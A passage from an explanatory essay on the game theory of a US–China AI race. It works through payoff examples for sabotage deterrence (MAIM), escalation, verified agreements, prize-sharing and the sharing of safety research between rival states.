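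RAND's payoffs can show how this changes the decision. As before, joint restraint is worth 6 and the racing advantage (k) is 2. Suppose that catastrophe causes the same harm whether one state races or both do, and that sabotage costs a state 1 and has an 80% chance of stopping the rival's project, which would return both states to joint restraint. If sabotage fails, the state is no better off than if it had neither raced nor sabotaged.

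| Harm if anyone races | Hold back and do nothing | Race too | Hold back and sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | −6 | −4 | 2.6 |

As in RAND's own version, racing is always 2 better than doing nothing, because the harm from a catastrophe is the same either way. But sabotage can remove the danger, so it becomes more attractive as the harm grows, and it is the best reply once the harm is above 1.75.

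A state that holds back alone is worse off by k + c1 than it would be under joint restraint, where c1 is the expected harm from the lone racer. Only k depends on who would win. Even a state that did not mind its rival winning would therefore have a motive to stop a project it thought might ruin everyone. The same motive could lead a state far ahead to sabotage a reckless project far behind it, or a country with no AI project to sabotage both rivals' projects.

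IAPS suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, since Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI. But only a state that believes in the danger has the motive to prevent it, and many influential people in China doubt that today's approach to AI will lead to superintelligence.

In the IAPS analysis, Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three steps. China must expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, China must then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives the steps probabilities of 70%, 60% and 60%, each conditional on the ones before. Multiplying them gives a chance of about 25% that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months.

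Critics doubt several parts of the plan. Rendall and colleagues cite *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay by Delaney and Peter Wildeford. One problem is that AI progress has no obvious line that a rival must not cross, because a country can add computing power a little at a time, whereas a nuclear strike is a single event. Delaney counters that uncertainty about the line can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is more cautious than it would be if nobody ever shot.

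Sabotage may also fail if the racing state moves its computers underground or spreads training across many sites. This would take time and money, and for now AI computing is concentrated in relatively few places. *Against racing to AGI* argues that very strong defences against hacking and other covert sabotage would leave only the threat of missile attacks, making the standoff dangerously unstable.

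A government that wanted MAIM to work might therefore leave its own projects somewhat exposed. IAPS lists two ways to do this. The government could build data centres far from cities and military bases, so an attack would kill fewer people, and it could stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so rivals could see what it was doing. But weaker security would also make it easier for a rival to catch up by stealing a model.

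### A collision over sabotage

Sabotage can start a second contest, and this one does resemble a game of chicken. One state threatens to attack unless the other stops its AI project, and the other threatens to retaliate if attacked. Either state can prevent war, the first by calling off the attack and the second by stopping its project.

In his third step, Delaney predicts which country would back down. He thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI, and that both countries could get most of what they want from a negotiated settlement. China would probably also have to limit its AI development, because the United States would be likely to escalate if China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own.

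American leaders might still refuse a settlement to avoid looking weak. Delaney suggests that they could present a slowdown as a response to their own safety concerns. That would let them back down without the contempt that Russell's drivers feared. They might also keep racing because they think China is bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings" came to little. If China began with small attacks and increased them gradually, it could show that it was serious while leaving time to negotiate.

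This contest is less like the driving story because a threatening state that backs down avoids war but remains exposed to the danger from the other state's AI. In the numbers above, holding back alone is worth 4 − c1. Suppose war is worth −10 to each side and would end both AI projects. The threatening state then prefers backing down to war only if c1 is below 14. If ruin would be a loss of 40 for that state, the chance of ruin must be below 35%.

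A government that thought the chance was 50% would rather fight, so it would not be playing a game of chicken. Its rival, believing that any sane government would back down, might carry on and cause a war. The people who take the danger from AI most seriously could therefore be the hardest to deter, particularly if they underestimate how bad the war would be or wrongly expect it to destroy every dangerous project.

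### Agreements and what they would have to change

A verified agreement could bring about joint restraint without an attack, and could also reduce what a state gains by cheating. In the earlier example of RAND's model with a harm of 1, racing alone is worth 7 and joint restraint 6, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors could detect a secret project early enough for the other state to respond, they might reduce the racing advantage (k) from 2 to 0.5. Racing alone would then be worth 5.5, less than joint restraint, and the game would become a stag hunt. A state that kept to the agreement while its rival cheated would get 4.5 instead of 3.

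Tan agrees that reliable monitoring would help while both states were far from deployment, because a leader that knew its rival was far behind would have time to work on safety. But he expects monitoring alone to cause trouble close to deployment, because a state that could see its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

Tan's remedy is to share the prize. In his example with an even chance of alignment and a ruin cost of 10, giving the follower 25% of the prize raises the trigger from 2 to 4. Eliminating the suicide region would require a share of about 45%, or 49.5% if the ruin cost is 100. These are very large shares for a winner to promise a rival it has just beaten.

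The promise would also be hard to believe. In discussing whether the United States could reassure China, IAPS notes that normal international pressure would no longer restrain a country with unrivalled power. One idea is to train the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to prevent anyone from building an AI without this safeguard. The leading state might not want to accept such strict limits, and the follower would have to trust that the training had worked.

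States can cooperate in smaller ways before they are ready for such an agreement. Amodei welcomes American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A prompt warning from one country might give the other time to disconnect important systems, which would reduce the harm from a lone racer (c1). Such a warning would have been useful to Australia after the Medicare breach. A hotline also does not require either country to slow down.

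### Giving safety research to a rival

A state that can't persuade its rival to slow down may still be able to make the rival's AI safer. Amodei argues that companies can adopt one another's technical safety methods once somebody publishes them, and the same could happen between countries. Suppose that in Tan's model a state's own AI has a 50% chance of being aligned, its rival's has a 30% chance, and ruin counts as a loss of 10. If the state shares a method that raises its rival's chance to 50%, its expected loss from letting the rival go first falls from 7 to 5. The saviour premium also disappears, so the state has less reason to rush.

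The rival has to use the method, though. It would probably adopt a technique with no drawbacks, but a state in a close race might ignore one that adds a year of testing. Some safety research would also make AI more capable, and a government might not want to share it with a rival.

Even a method that only reduces harm can weaken restraint. Suppose, with RAND's payoffs and a racing advantage of 2, that shared research reduces the harm from 3 to 1, whether one state races or both do. If the states were already racing, each state's payoff rises from 3 to 5. But if fear of a catastrophe had kept them from racing, each had 6. The safer technology turns their stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, and they may both race and end up with 5 each. An agreement with inspections and penalties could prevent this, because restraint would no longer depend only on how dangerous each state thought the technology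 was.
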